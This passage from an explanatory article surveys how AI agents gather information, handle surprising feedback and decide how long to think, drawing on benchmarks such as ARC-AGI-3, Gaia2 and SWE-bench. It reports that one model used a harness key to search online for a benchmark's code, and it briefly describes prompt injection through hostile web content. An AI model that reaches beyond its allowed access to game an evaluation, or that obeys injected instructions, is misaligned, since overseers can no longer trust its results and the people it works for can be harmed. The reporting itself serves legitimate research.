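$$5 + 0.665 \times 200 + 0.06 \times 500 + 0.275 \times 300 = 250.50$$

The page's errors cost the traveller $15.50 compared with a page that is always right, but looking is still much better than cancelling blind.

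The value of information is the improvement an observation brings to the decision, before subtracting its price. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to a model that must decide whether to ask its user a question. Adapted to any observation *o*, their formula is

$$\text{VoI} = \sum_{o} \Pr(o)\, V(b_o) \;-\; V(b)$$

Here *V* is the average result of the best choice the agent can make under a given belief, and *bₒ* is its belief after seeing *o*. For the unreliable page, the average cost falls from $290 to $245.50, so the information is worth $44.50. The agent should look if looking costs less than that.

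An observation has no value if every possible result would lead to the same choice. Suppose the agent has just seen "sold out" and can reload the page once more before it must decide. Even if the page now shows "available", the probability of a seat rises only to 0.409, which is below two thirds, so the agent will take B anyway and the second look wastes $5. After a first "available", on the other hand, a second look could change the decision. It is worth about $8.66, slightly more than its price. (If the error comes from a saved copy of the page, reloading may show the same copy again, and a second look is worth nothing in either case.)

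Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After hearing the tiger once, the agent can be 85% sure where it is, but opening the other door would lose 6.5 points on average. If the agent can play indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required difference rises from two to five.

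A POMDP treats listening like any other action. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that in general every action both changes the world and provides information. A robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and a robot that hits a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. An agent can therefore use a single calculation to compare opening a page with paying for a ticket, based on the time or money each would take and the information each would provide.

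Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the quantities in this calculation: how likely each of the user's possible wishes was, how the user might answer a question, and how much the answer would improve the final choice. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. They give the example of "book a flight to London", a request that needs a question because it leaves out the budget, the time of day and whether a stopover is acceptable. A more capable model might guess these details better, but only the user can decide them.

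Recent models still often fail to get the information they need. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning staff, in which a simulated employee knew facts missing from the records. When the models received all these facts at the start, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 5 to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask for the facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58 to 98% of tasks. The models were the same in both conditions, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning.

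For each missing fact, Tang and colleagues also computed the most a planner could lose by not knowing it, whereas the value of information uses the average. In a task about blending ingredients for sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best recipe unchanged, so there was no reason to ask about it. The true price of maltose did change the recipe. Across all the tasks, the models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32 to 41% of similar-sounding facts that would not. The simulated staff member answered only questions about specific things, so asking "any other constraints?" revealed nothing. This rule makes the task harder than talking to a helpful colleague, but it applied to both kinds of fact, so it doesn't explain why the models were so poor at telling them apart.

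### Language models without a state estimator

Most agents built on language models have no component like Kaelbling and colleagues' state estimator. Instead, the model rereads the whole record before each step. In principle this is enough, because the belief can be calculated from the record. But a language model may respond differently to "available, then sold out" and "sold out, then available", even though both justify the same belief.

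Chattopadhayay and Halder address this by having a separate program update the belief using Bayes' rule. The model receives only the resulting probabilities, not the record of past actions and observations. They tested this on the tiger problem and a simulated attack on a computer network, and report higher scores, better-calibrated beliefs and more consistent decisions than with other methods, including chain of thought, ReAct and a model that tracked its beliefs in words.

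Their program has to start with a list of all possible states and the probabilities that connect them. That list is easy to write for two doors and a tiger, but nobody has one for an airline's website. Even with a complete list, Kaelbling and colleagues found their exact method impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Later methods find good approximate policies for larger problems, but if there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case.

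*PABU* (2026) treats both the workings of the environment and the ideal way to update a belief as unknown, and instead trains a language model to write its own compact summary. The theory still gives a standard for judging such summaries, including the shortened record that a harness makes when the prompt grows too long. A summary can drop the text of every page the agent has opened without harming its decisions, as long as what remains leads to the same beliefs. If it leaves out that flight A once appeared as "sold out", the agent may put the probability of a seat at 0.917 when it should be 0.409, and cancel a ticket it should have kept.

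## Feedback that cannot be fully predicted

In the flight example, the agent didn't know whether flight A had a seat, but it knew everything else it needed: the probability of a seat, the page's error rate and every possible result of each action. Agents rarely know this much about real websites, and the result of an action can be unexpected for several reasons.

### Five explanations for one error message

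If the agent clicks "pay" for flight A and gets the message "Booking could not be completed", the right next step depends on why the booking failed.

| Source of surprise | What may have happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The flight was full before the agent opened the page | Look at the seat map, then choose another flight |
| Chance | The payment system occasionally fails at random | Check that the first payment didn't go through, then try again |
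| Change caused by time or other people | Another traveller bought the last seat while the agent compared fares | Reload the page and plan again |
| False or hostile content | The booking succeeded and the message is wrong, or a fraudster wrote it to lure travellers to a fake payment page | Check the airline's own list of bookings, and follow no instructions in the message |
| Rules the agent doesn't know | The airline won't sell this fare to someone who already has a ticket for that route | Explore with steps that are easy to undo, or ask the airline |

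Hidden state and chance can look the same until the agent repeats the action. A payment that failed at random may succeed the second time, but an attempt to book a full flight will fail again. *Memento 3* (2026) describes a puzzle game with no randomness, where fog covers everything outside the player's immediate surroundings in the last level. Repeating a move there doesn't help the player predict what is under the fog, so the player has to explore to find out.

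Fares and seat availability can change during the task, so the agent should check them again just before paying, even if the first check was reliable.

False content is often an honest mistake. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Armin Catovic, 2026) describes a data agent at the software company Funnel whose saved instructions named database tables that didn't exist. Hostile content is harder to handle, because its author chooses the error. The calculation with the unreliable airline page assumed that errors were random, so checking the page again could help. A fraudster's page will show the same lie every time, so the agent needs a source the fraudster doesn't control. Such a page may also contain instructions addressed to the agent, an attack called prompt injection. The harness puts these instructions in the same prompt as the traveller's request, so the model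 has to recognise that they don't come from the traveller.

If the agent doesn't know the rules, it can't list the possible results of an action. It may have to explore, which means taking an action mainly to see what happens. Asking somebody who knows the answer is usually quicker and safer.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of how well an agent can discover unknown rules. The test consists of 135 small video games, each shown as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which objects matter or what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered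 so far.

The foundation's previous test, ARC-AGI-2, uses static puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. The solver has all the evidence from the start, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 has to produce it by making moves. A player who presses a key and sees an object rotate has to decide whether to experiment further or start using the key to win.

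The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human player finished a level in *h* actions on a first attempt, and the agent finishes it in *a* actions, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An agent that beats the human baseline earns a little extra, up to a cap. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the last counts five times as much as the first. Thinking does not lower the score, but an exploratory move counts as much as any other. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring the ratio penalizes unguided exploration especially heavily.

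The best model at launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. The foundation contrasted these results with the 100% of games that humans can solve, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

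### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Many researchers saw interaction as a separate ability that reasoning models lacked. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expected the new games to require "new AI capabilities", including exploration and goal-setting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, concluded from an early trial that even systems good at static reasoning could not learn by themselves. The best system in that trial scored 12.58%, but it was a small image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, so its score is little evidence of what a reasoning model can do.

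By July there was better evidence for a gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of the problem to the harness. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

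ARC Prize has since reported results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long records. The table gives scores on the games reserved for testing commercial models.

| Model and month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
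| GPT-5.6, July | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its reports on individual models. The November scores on the standard setup come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

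ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so its success didn't come from trying everything. It kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

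These results refute the strong claim that reasoning models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. They also show that a low score can be misleading when the harness discards the model's reasoning. The adapted setup gives the model no advice about the games and only lets it remember its own reasoning, as human players do, so its results are a fair measure of what the whole agent can do.

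A model's score on static puzzles still doesn't reliably predict how well it will do on interactive tasks. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. (The list includes results from both setups, which may account for some of the difference.) The rapid rise in scores also doesn't prove that static reasoning carried over by itself, because companies may have trained the newer models on more interactive tasks, perhaps including similar games.

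The games also leave out most sources of surprise. Nothing happens by chance, nothing changes unless the player acts, and nobody tries to deceive the player. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but asks how robust the model's ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

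### When the situation changes during the task

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone where events occur while the agent works. The phone has twelve apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and cabs, which contain an invented user's data. In one task, the user plans to view a property with a friend and asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. The friend's reply arrives during the task, so the agent can't plan everything at the start.

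In Gaia2, the clock runs even while the model thinks. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind Gaia2, notes that time in VendingBench, a simulated vending business, advances only when the agent acts. New events in VendingBench arrive in a batch each simulated morning. Gaia2's harness adds notifications of important events to the prompt before the model's next step but filters out less important ones, so the agent may have to open an app to discover a change.

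In Gaia2, a separate program compares the agent's state-changing actions with those that human annotators specified. The agent can read any number of messages and calendar entries without losing points, although reading takes time. In ARC-AGI-3, every exploratory move lowers the score, so an agent that checks everything twice might do well on Gaia2 but badly on ARC-AGI-3.

Froger and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the scores don't measure what current models can do. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 42.1%. Comparing its results at different levels of reasoning effort is still informative, because the model and the tasks stay the same.

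| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Searching for information | Ambiguous requests | Adapting to events | Random errors and distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 26.2% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 13.1% |
| Low | 64.2% | 39.6% | 30.2% | 28.3% |
| High | 79.6% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 35.4% |

On tasks that required adapting to events, GPT-5 scored about twice as high with high effort as with minimal effort. This is more direct evidence that reasoning helps in interaction than a comparison between different models. On tasks with deadlines, however, GPT-5 scored 0% at high effort because it thought for too long. Even at high effort, it did much worse on the adaptation tasks than on the search tasks, though the tasks also differ in other ways, so events may not explain the whole difference.

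The ambiguous requests tested whether agents would ask for clarification when an instruction was contradictory, impossible or had more than one meaning. In these cases, the hidden state includes what the user wants, which no app can show. To test how agents handle random errors, Froger and colleagues made tools fail unpredictably and sent the agent irrelevant messages such as spam. The agent had to retry some calls and ignore some observations, and most of the models scored below 20%.

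### When the user also acts

In the airline tasks described earlier, the customer supplies information but only the agent can use tools. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds tasks in which the customer also acts. The agent works for a phone company and helps a customer with a problem such as mobile data not working. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can check the phone or turn off airplane mode.

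The agent therefore has to give clear instructions, and it learns what happened only if the customer tells it. Another language model plays the customer and can use 30 simulated phone functions. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works. Barres and colleagues built 2,285 such tasks by combining simple faults, and used 114 in their tests.

To find out how much the customer's involvement mattered, the researchers gave the agent a written description of the problem and control of every tool, including those on the phone. The success rates of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, were 18 and 25 percentage points lower when the models had to work through the customer instead. The faults and repairs were the same, so a model that could have fixed the phone itself sometimes failed to guide someone else through the repair.

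In another version, Barres and colleagues gave the agent the correct sequence of steps but left the customer in control of the phone. This also improved the results, especially for o4-mini, so finding the repair was part of the difficulty, as well as coordinating with the customer. With the customer involved, success was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

The simulated customer also introduces false content. Human reviewers found customer errors in 16% of the conversations about phones and 47% of those about flights. An error made the task impossible in 6% of the phone conversations and 13% of the flight conversations, so some failures in the flight tests are not evidence about the agent's ability. Barres and colleagues think the phone tasks had fewer errors because the simulated phone limited what the customer could do and report.

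### Receiving feedback without using it

An agent can also receive accurate feedback and gain nothing from it. In October 2026, Catovic compared two models in Funnel's data agent by randomly assigning each new task to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or to Claude Opus 4.8. In two runs, GLM repeated the same successful database query, 113 times in one and 254 times in the other. In one case it was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a preview of 20 rows, so the repeated calls brought it no closer to the missing rows.

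The first result was useful, and the second might have ruled out a temporary fault. After that, the agent had good reason to expect the same 20 rows, so further results added no information. A harness that checks only for error messages would not detect the problem, because there were none.

Catovic blames both the harness and the model. He recommends that tools clearly distinguish a preview from a complete result, and that the harness detect repeated calls and limit the total. The model mattered too, since Claude Opus 4.8 overcame most of the same problems. GLM averaged 7.8 seconds per model call, compared with 18.1 for Opus, but it made 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11 and took 14% longer to finish.

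A subtler failure is to notice the result of an action but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which both scored under 1%. Most often, a model failed in this way, seeing what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container before pouring to reproduce a target picture.

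Even success can mislead an agent. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough that the mistake didn't matter. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets because that seemed to have worked before. It would have done better to test its explanation for the first win before relying on it.

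GPT-5.5, by contrast, often thought of the right explanation but didn't settle on it. In a game about mirrored movement, it recognised the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and other familiar games. An agent can therefore fail by dropping a theory too soon, as well as by holding on to one for too long.

### How feedback makes acting easier

Feedback that an agent can't predict can also reveal mistakes that more thinking would miss. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether models could correct their own answers to reasoning questions without outside information about whether those answers were right. After reviewing and revising their answers, the models often did no better, and sometimes did worse. Earlier studies had reported improvements partly because they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop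 revising.

A simple calculation shows how a review can do harm. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*. A review corrects a wrong answer with probability *f* and spoils a right one with probability *b*. The model's accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)f - pb$$

With invented values of *p* = 0.7, *f* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, accuracy falls from 70% to 69%. The model is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it starts with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. If it keeps reviewing its answers and these rates stay the same, its accuracy approaches two thirds.

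Now suppose the answer is a computer program and the agent can run a reliable set of tests. It keeps every program that passes, so *b* is zero, and one round of revision raises accuracy to 76%. If the agent keeps revising the programs that fail, and each revision has the same one-in-five chance of success, accuracy reaches about 90% after five rounds. This doesn't require the model to get better at spotting its own mistakes, because the tests show which programs to keep.

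Models have improved at self-correction since 2023. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1-Zero learned it through reinforcement learning, from scores on their attempts. This outside feedback taught them to review their reasoning, and they can do so without it while answering. The finding by Huang and colleagues therefore applies to models without this training and is not a permanent limit.

The training doesn't make self-correction reliable in every situation. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala et al., 2026) reviews studies in which models revised their conclusions inconsistently when given new information. Many of the models had trouble making justified revisions without also becoming too ready to make unjustified ones.

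Software tasks can become much easier for an agent when the environment returns useful errors. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the early history of SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real problems in published programs. At first, models received some of the relevant code and had to write the whole fix directly. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Researchers then gave models a terminal to search the code and edit files. Other coding agents run their programs and use the results to find mistakes, so they don't have to predict every consequence of a change before making it.

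GPT-6 Astra did something similar in ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize tested it with a harness that could run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. If a patrol turned up in the wrong place, the mismatch showed that Astra's model of the game was wrong, and Astra could correct it before planning the next moves.

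## When to stop thinking and act

GPT-6 Astra had to stop predicting and make a move before it could compare its predictions with the game. At each step, any agent can think longer, gather information, or change something. Thinking uses tokens and time. Developers can set a model's reasoning effort, but the best amount of thought varies from step to step.

### The value of further thought

Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of it in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. On their account, an agent should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the cost of the time. If *V* is the expected result of whichever action looks best, the net value of thinking for a time *t* is

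$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{after}}] - V_{\text{now}} - C(t)$$

where *C*(*t*) is what the delay costs. This has the same form as the value of information, except that the agent learns from its own calculation rather than from an observation. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of the relevant chapter, lists two situations in which thinking isn't worthwhile: when the time costs more than the gain, and when thinking can't make a difference.

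Suppose the agent in the flight task can exchange the old ticket for flight B at $300, or for flight C at a price it hasn't worked out. C's price depends on several fees and a credit, all of them in rules the agent has already read. At a glance, the total is equally likely to be $240 or $340. The agent has three options:

- It can act now and take C, which costs $290 on average.
- It can think for one minute and work out the price, with a 90% chance of getting it right. If the answer is $240, it takes C, which then costs $250 on average because the answer may be wrong. If the answer is $340, it takes B. The average is $275.
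- It can look, by clicking through the booking pages for three minutes until the site shows the exact price. It then takes the cheaper flight, for an average of $270.

The best option depends on the price of delay. The table adds that price to each average.

| Cost of delay | Act now | Think for 1 minute | Look for 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a minute | $290 | $276 | **$273** |
| $5 a minute | $290 | **$280** | $285 |
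| $20 a minute | **$290** | $295 | $330 |

At $5 a minute, the agent should think once and then stop. If its calculation gives $240, checking that figure on the site would save another $4 on average but cost $15. If B cost $400 instead of $300, C would be cheaper at either price, so the agent would gain nothing by thinking, even if thinking were free.

Russell and Wefald assumed that an agent knows what each action will lead to, but not yet how good that result is. C's price fits this assumption because the agent can calculate it from information it already has, but the free seat on flight A in the earlier example doesn't, because the agent could only find it by looking.

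A real agent also doesn't know in advance that a minute of thought will produce the right answer 90% of the time, and estimating this takes time too. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes a system that used incomplete knowledge of how well its reasoning methods perform to decide how much effort to spend on a problem before acting, with an application in medicine. Language models don't normally calculate this explicitly, but rely on habits from training, which can be poor.

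### Overthinking in software agents

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, made an early study of these habits. They examined 4,018 trajectories (their results section counts 3,908) from 19 models working on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems. By overthinking, they meant relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They described three patterns:

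- In analysis paralysis, the agent makes ever more elaborate plans and carries out little of them.
- In rogue actions, it responds to an error by issuing several commands at once, each of which depends on the one before, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In premature disengagement, it ends the task because of what it predicts would happen, without checking.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory from 0 to 10, where 10 meant the agent had ignored the environment completely. Its input didn't include whether the agent had solved the problem. Four experts also scored 20 of the trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

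Reasoning models averaged a score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models, and models with higher scores solved fewer problems. This is only a correlation. A model that is poor at programming may both solve fewer problems and have a higher score, and small models did tend to have higher scores.

Cuadron and colleagues also compared settings of OpenAI's o1. It solved 29.1% of the problems for $1,400 with high reasoning effort, and 21.0% for $400 with low effort. When they ran the low setting twice and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3% for $800. Three low-effort runs solved 30.3% for $1,200, about the same share as one high-effort run.

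Comparing two runs by the same model on the same problem gives better evidence than comparing different models. Choosing between the runs at random would have solved about 21% of the problems, so the score helped to identify successful runs. But Claude may have favoured runs in which the agent tested its fix, so the result doesn't show that the failed runs would have succeeded with less thought.

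o1 had a slightly lower overthinking score with high effort (2.43) than with low effort (2.77), so overthinking in this sense is not the same as thinking for a long time. OpenAI hid o1's thoughts, so Claude had to judge o1 by its actions. The harness made a larger difference than effort did. When o1 could use its native format for tool calls, it solved 47.7% of tasks with high effort instead of 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. The same change raised o1's score on a separate test of tool use only from 36% to 41%, so the format may not explain the whole improvement.

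*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) proposes spending more of an agent's budget on interaction, so the agent has more steps to explore, go back and change its plan. The paper presents this as a complement to more thought per step. It also introduces a form of reinforcement learning for web agents that adjusts how many steps they take during training.

### What higher effort buys

Raising a model's reasoning effort often makes it a better agent on software tasks, which we would not expect if long thoughts generally led agents to neglect their environment. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) gave models 20 requests for new features in Fizzy, an application written with the web framework Ruby on Rails. Each model attempted each request three times at its default effort and three times at its highest.

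| Model | Success, default → highest | Total cost | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 | 9 → 24 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 | 11 → 30 min |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 | 3 → 19 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 | 24 → 33 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 | 23 → 45 min |
| Grok 4.6 | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 | 17 → 24 min |
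| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 | 27 → 25 min |

The settings aren't comparable between companies. The highest one used three to eight times as many reasoning tokens per step for OpenAI's models, but only about 60% more for Claude Opus 5, 25% more for Grok and 3% more for Gemini. Gemini's lower score is therefore almost no evidence about the effects of thinking. With 60 runs per setting, Opus's gain of four runs could also be luck. Fable is a clearer case of wasted effort, because it failed the same requests on the same checks and took twice as long.

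Luna's improvement came with a change in its actions. At the default effort setting, it took 19 steps per run and guessed, while at the highest it took 90 steps and ran the application's tests five times as often. Higher effort can also lead an agent to unintended sources of information. In an initial test, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash solved 7 runs at default effort and 22 at maximum, but in 14 of those 22, it had used a key from the harness to have another model search for Fizzy's code online. After Kryukov and colleagues blocked this, it solved 10.

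In a November 2026 cost study, *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues tested Kimi-K3, whose full reasoning is visible, on the same customer service, software and other tool-use tasks at four effort settings. Success rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, but the maximum setting brought no measurable further gain. At that setting, 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change.

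A language model acting as judge rated 66% of the thoughts at maximum effort as useful. As effort increased, checking results grew most as a share of the reasoning on software tasks, while looking things up grew most on customer service tasks. Drawing conclusions from information the agent already had took up a smaller or roughly unchanged share. The agent also took more turns on software tasks, so part of the larger budget went to more interaction.

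Thinking can also replace actions if it comes at the right point. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which one small model, the orchestrator, plans the work and passes parts of it to others that search the web, run code or read files. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, the system answered 12.7% correctly when no model wrote out its thoughts, 23.0% when only the orchestrator did, and 15.8% when only the other models did. Across the tests, thinking in the orchestrator cut the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 and added 0.6 seconds per question. Thinking in the other models added 6.1 seconds and did not reduce the number of calls. These were small models with low scores, but the comparison shows that thinking can help more when a model is deciding what to do next than when it is carrying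 out an assigned task.

### When the environment keeps moving

A program's files stay the same while an agent thinks about them, but a match in the online battle game League of Legends continues. Yu (2026) tested models in this game in *LOLPlay*, where the agent sees screenshots and controls a character with a mouse and keyboard. Each of the 36 tasks has a goal, such as reaching a certain level or destroying a tower, and a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes. Two experienced players completed all of them. Yu ran three models at three levels of effort, for a total of 324 attempts.

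No model did better at high effort than at low. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 25.0% of the tasks at low and medium effort and 16.7% at high. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 13.9% at low effort to 11.1% at high, and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash fell from 5.6% to zero. High effort more than doubled Astra's average response time, from 7.5 to 16.7 seconds, which reduced its average number of responses per task from 44 to 27.

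In one attempt, Astra took 144 seconds to respond to a screenshot of its character fighting monsters. In that time, the character killed one monster and then died. Astra's response included a click on a point in the fight, but the next screenshot showed the character back at its base, with an inactivity warning covering that point.

Yu cautions that the experiment doesn't isolate delay as the cause. Astra's decline amounts to three tasks out of 36, response times include network delays, and the experiment had no paused version of the game for comparison. Speed alone wasn't enough. DeepSeek responded in under three seconds at low effort and got twice as many turns as Astra, but in one recorded game it spent many of them clicking in the wrong places.

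In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had already varied the time pressure itself. They used three simple games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards apples and cooking with a partner. Each game advanced one step whenever the agent had produced a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it had finished thinking. If no action was ready, the game used a default, such as continuing in the same direction. Counting tokens instead of seconds kept hardware speed from affecting the results.

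The best amount of thought depends on both the difficulty of the decision and the speed of the environment. An agent that used DeepSeek-R1 to plan several moves ahead scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 when it had 4,000. In a game of Snake, it hit a wall because its plan started from where the snake had been before it began thinking. An agent that had to answer within every step acted in time but planned badly, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Time limits also mattered in Gaia2, where GPT-5 at high effort scored zero on tasks with deadlines.

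### When the clock isn't the problem

More thinking can also fail to help when the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed. The agents should have discovered this and left the code alone. Instead, the five models tested made needless changes in 35 to 65% of cases. The researchers call this an action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be right.

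Reasoning effort made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest effort. The difference may be noise, because the rate at the highest effort was 60.5% in the main experiment.

The instructions mattered much more. When the prompt instructed GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug before addressing it, the model left the code alone in only 47.5% of cases. This rose to 88.5% when the prompt also allowed it to make no change if there was nothing to fix. The model could evidently tell that the bug was gone, but it often needed permission to leave the code alone. In some runs, agents realised that the problem no longer existed and edited the code anyway.

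Gloaguen and colleagues also tested the better prompt on 150 cases in which an earlier fix had been incomplete or wrong, so the code did need a change. GPT-5.4 mini made no change in 77.3% of these cases with the ordinary prompt and in 93.6% with the better one. Permission to do nothing made the model more passive, but didn't help it recognise when a fix was needed.

Thinking can hurt performance even when the environment doesn't change while the model thinks. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in simulated homes. Each turn, the model received a picture and chose one movement, such as turning 15 degrees left. With thinking on, the models got better overall at describing what they saw and at planning household tasks, but worse at walking up to an object and at turning the camera to centre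 it.

Peng and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning interferes with simple movements. Another possibility is that a model judges a small angle better directly from the picture than from its own description of it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers just two models from 2025. (Robot designers often avoid the problem by pairing a slow planner with a fast controller.)

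### Time, information or training?

Time pressure is the best-supported explanation for these mixed results because Wen and colleagues varied it while keeping the agent and the games the same. In the metareasoning formula, a faster environment increases the penalty *C*(*t*), so an agent should stop thinking sooner. But time pressure can't explain the needless edits or the clumsy movements in simulated homes, where nothing happened while the models were thinking.

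Missing information could explain why more effort helps in some software tasks and not others. Luna did better when it ran more tests, which gave it facts it couldn't have worked out by reasoning. A model that only thinks longer about the same evidence may soon reach a point where further thought wouldn't change its next action. However, none of the software experiments varied the amount of thought while holding the number of actions fixed, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from better reasoning and how much from additional tests.

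Training may determine how a model uses a larger thinking budget. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the action bias to reinforcement learning on tasks that almost always require a code change. They infer this from what such training usually contains and didn't retrain a model to check. Their explanation would account for why more thinking hardly reduced the needless edits, since a model that has learned to produce a fix every time can use the extra thinking to make the fix more careful.

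### Training an agent to choose when to think

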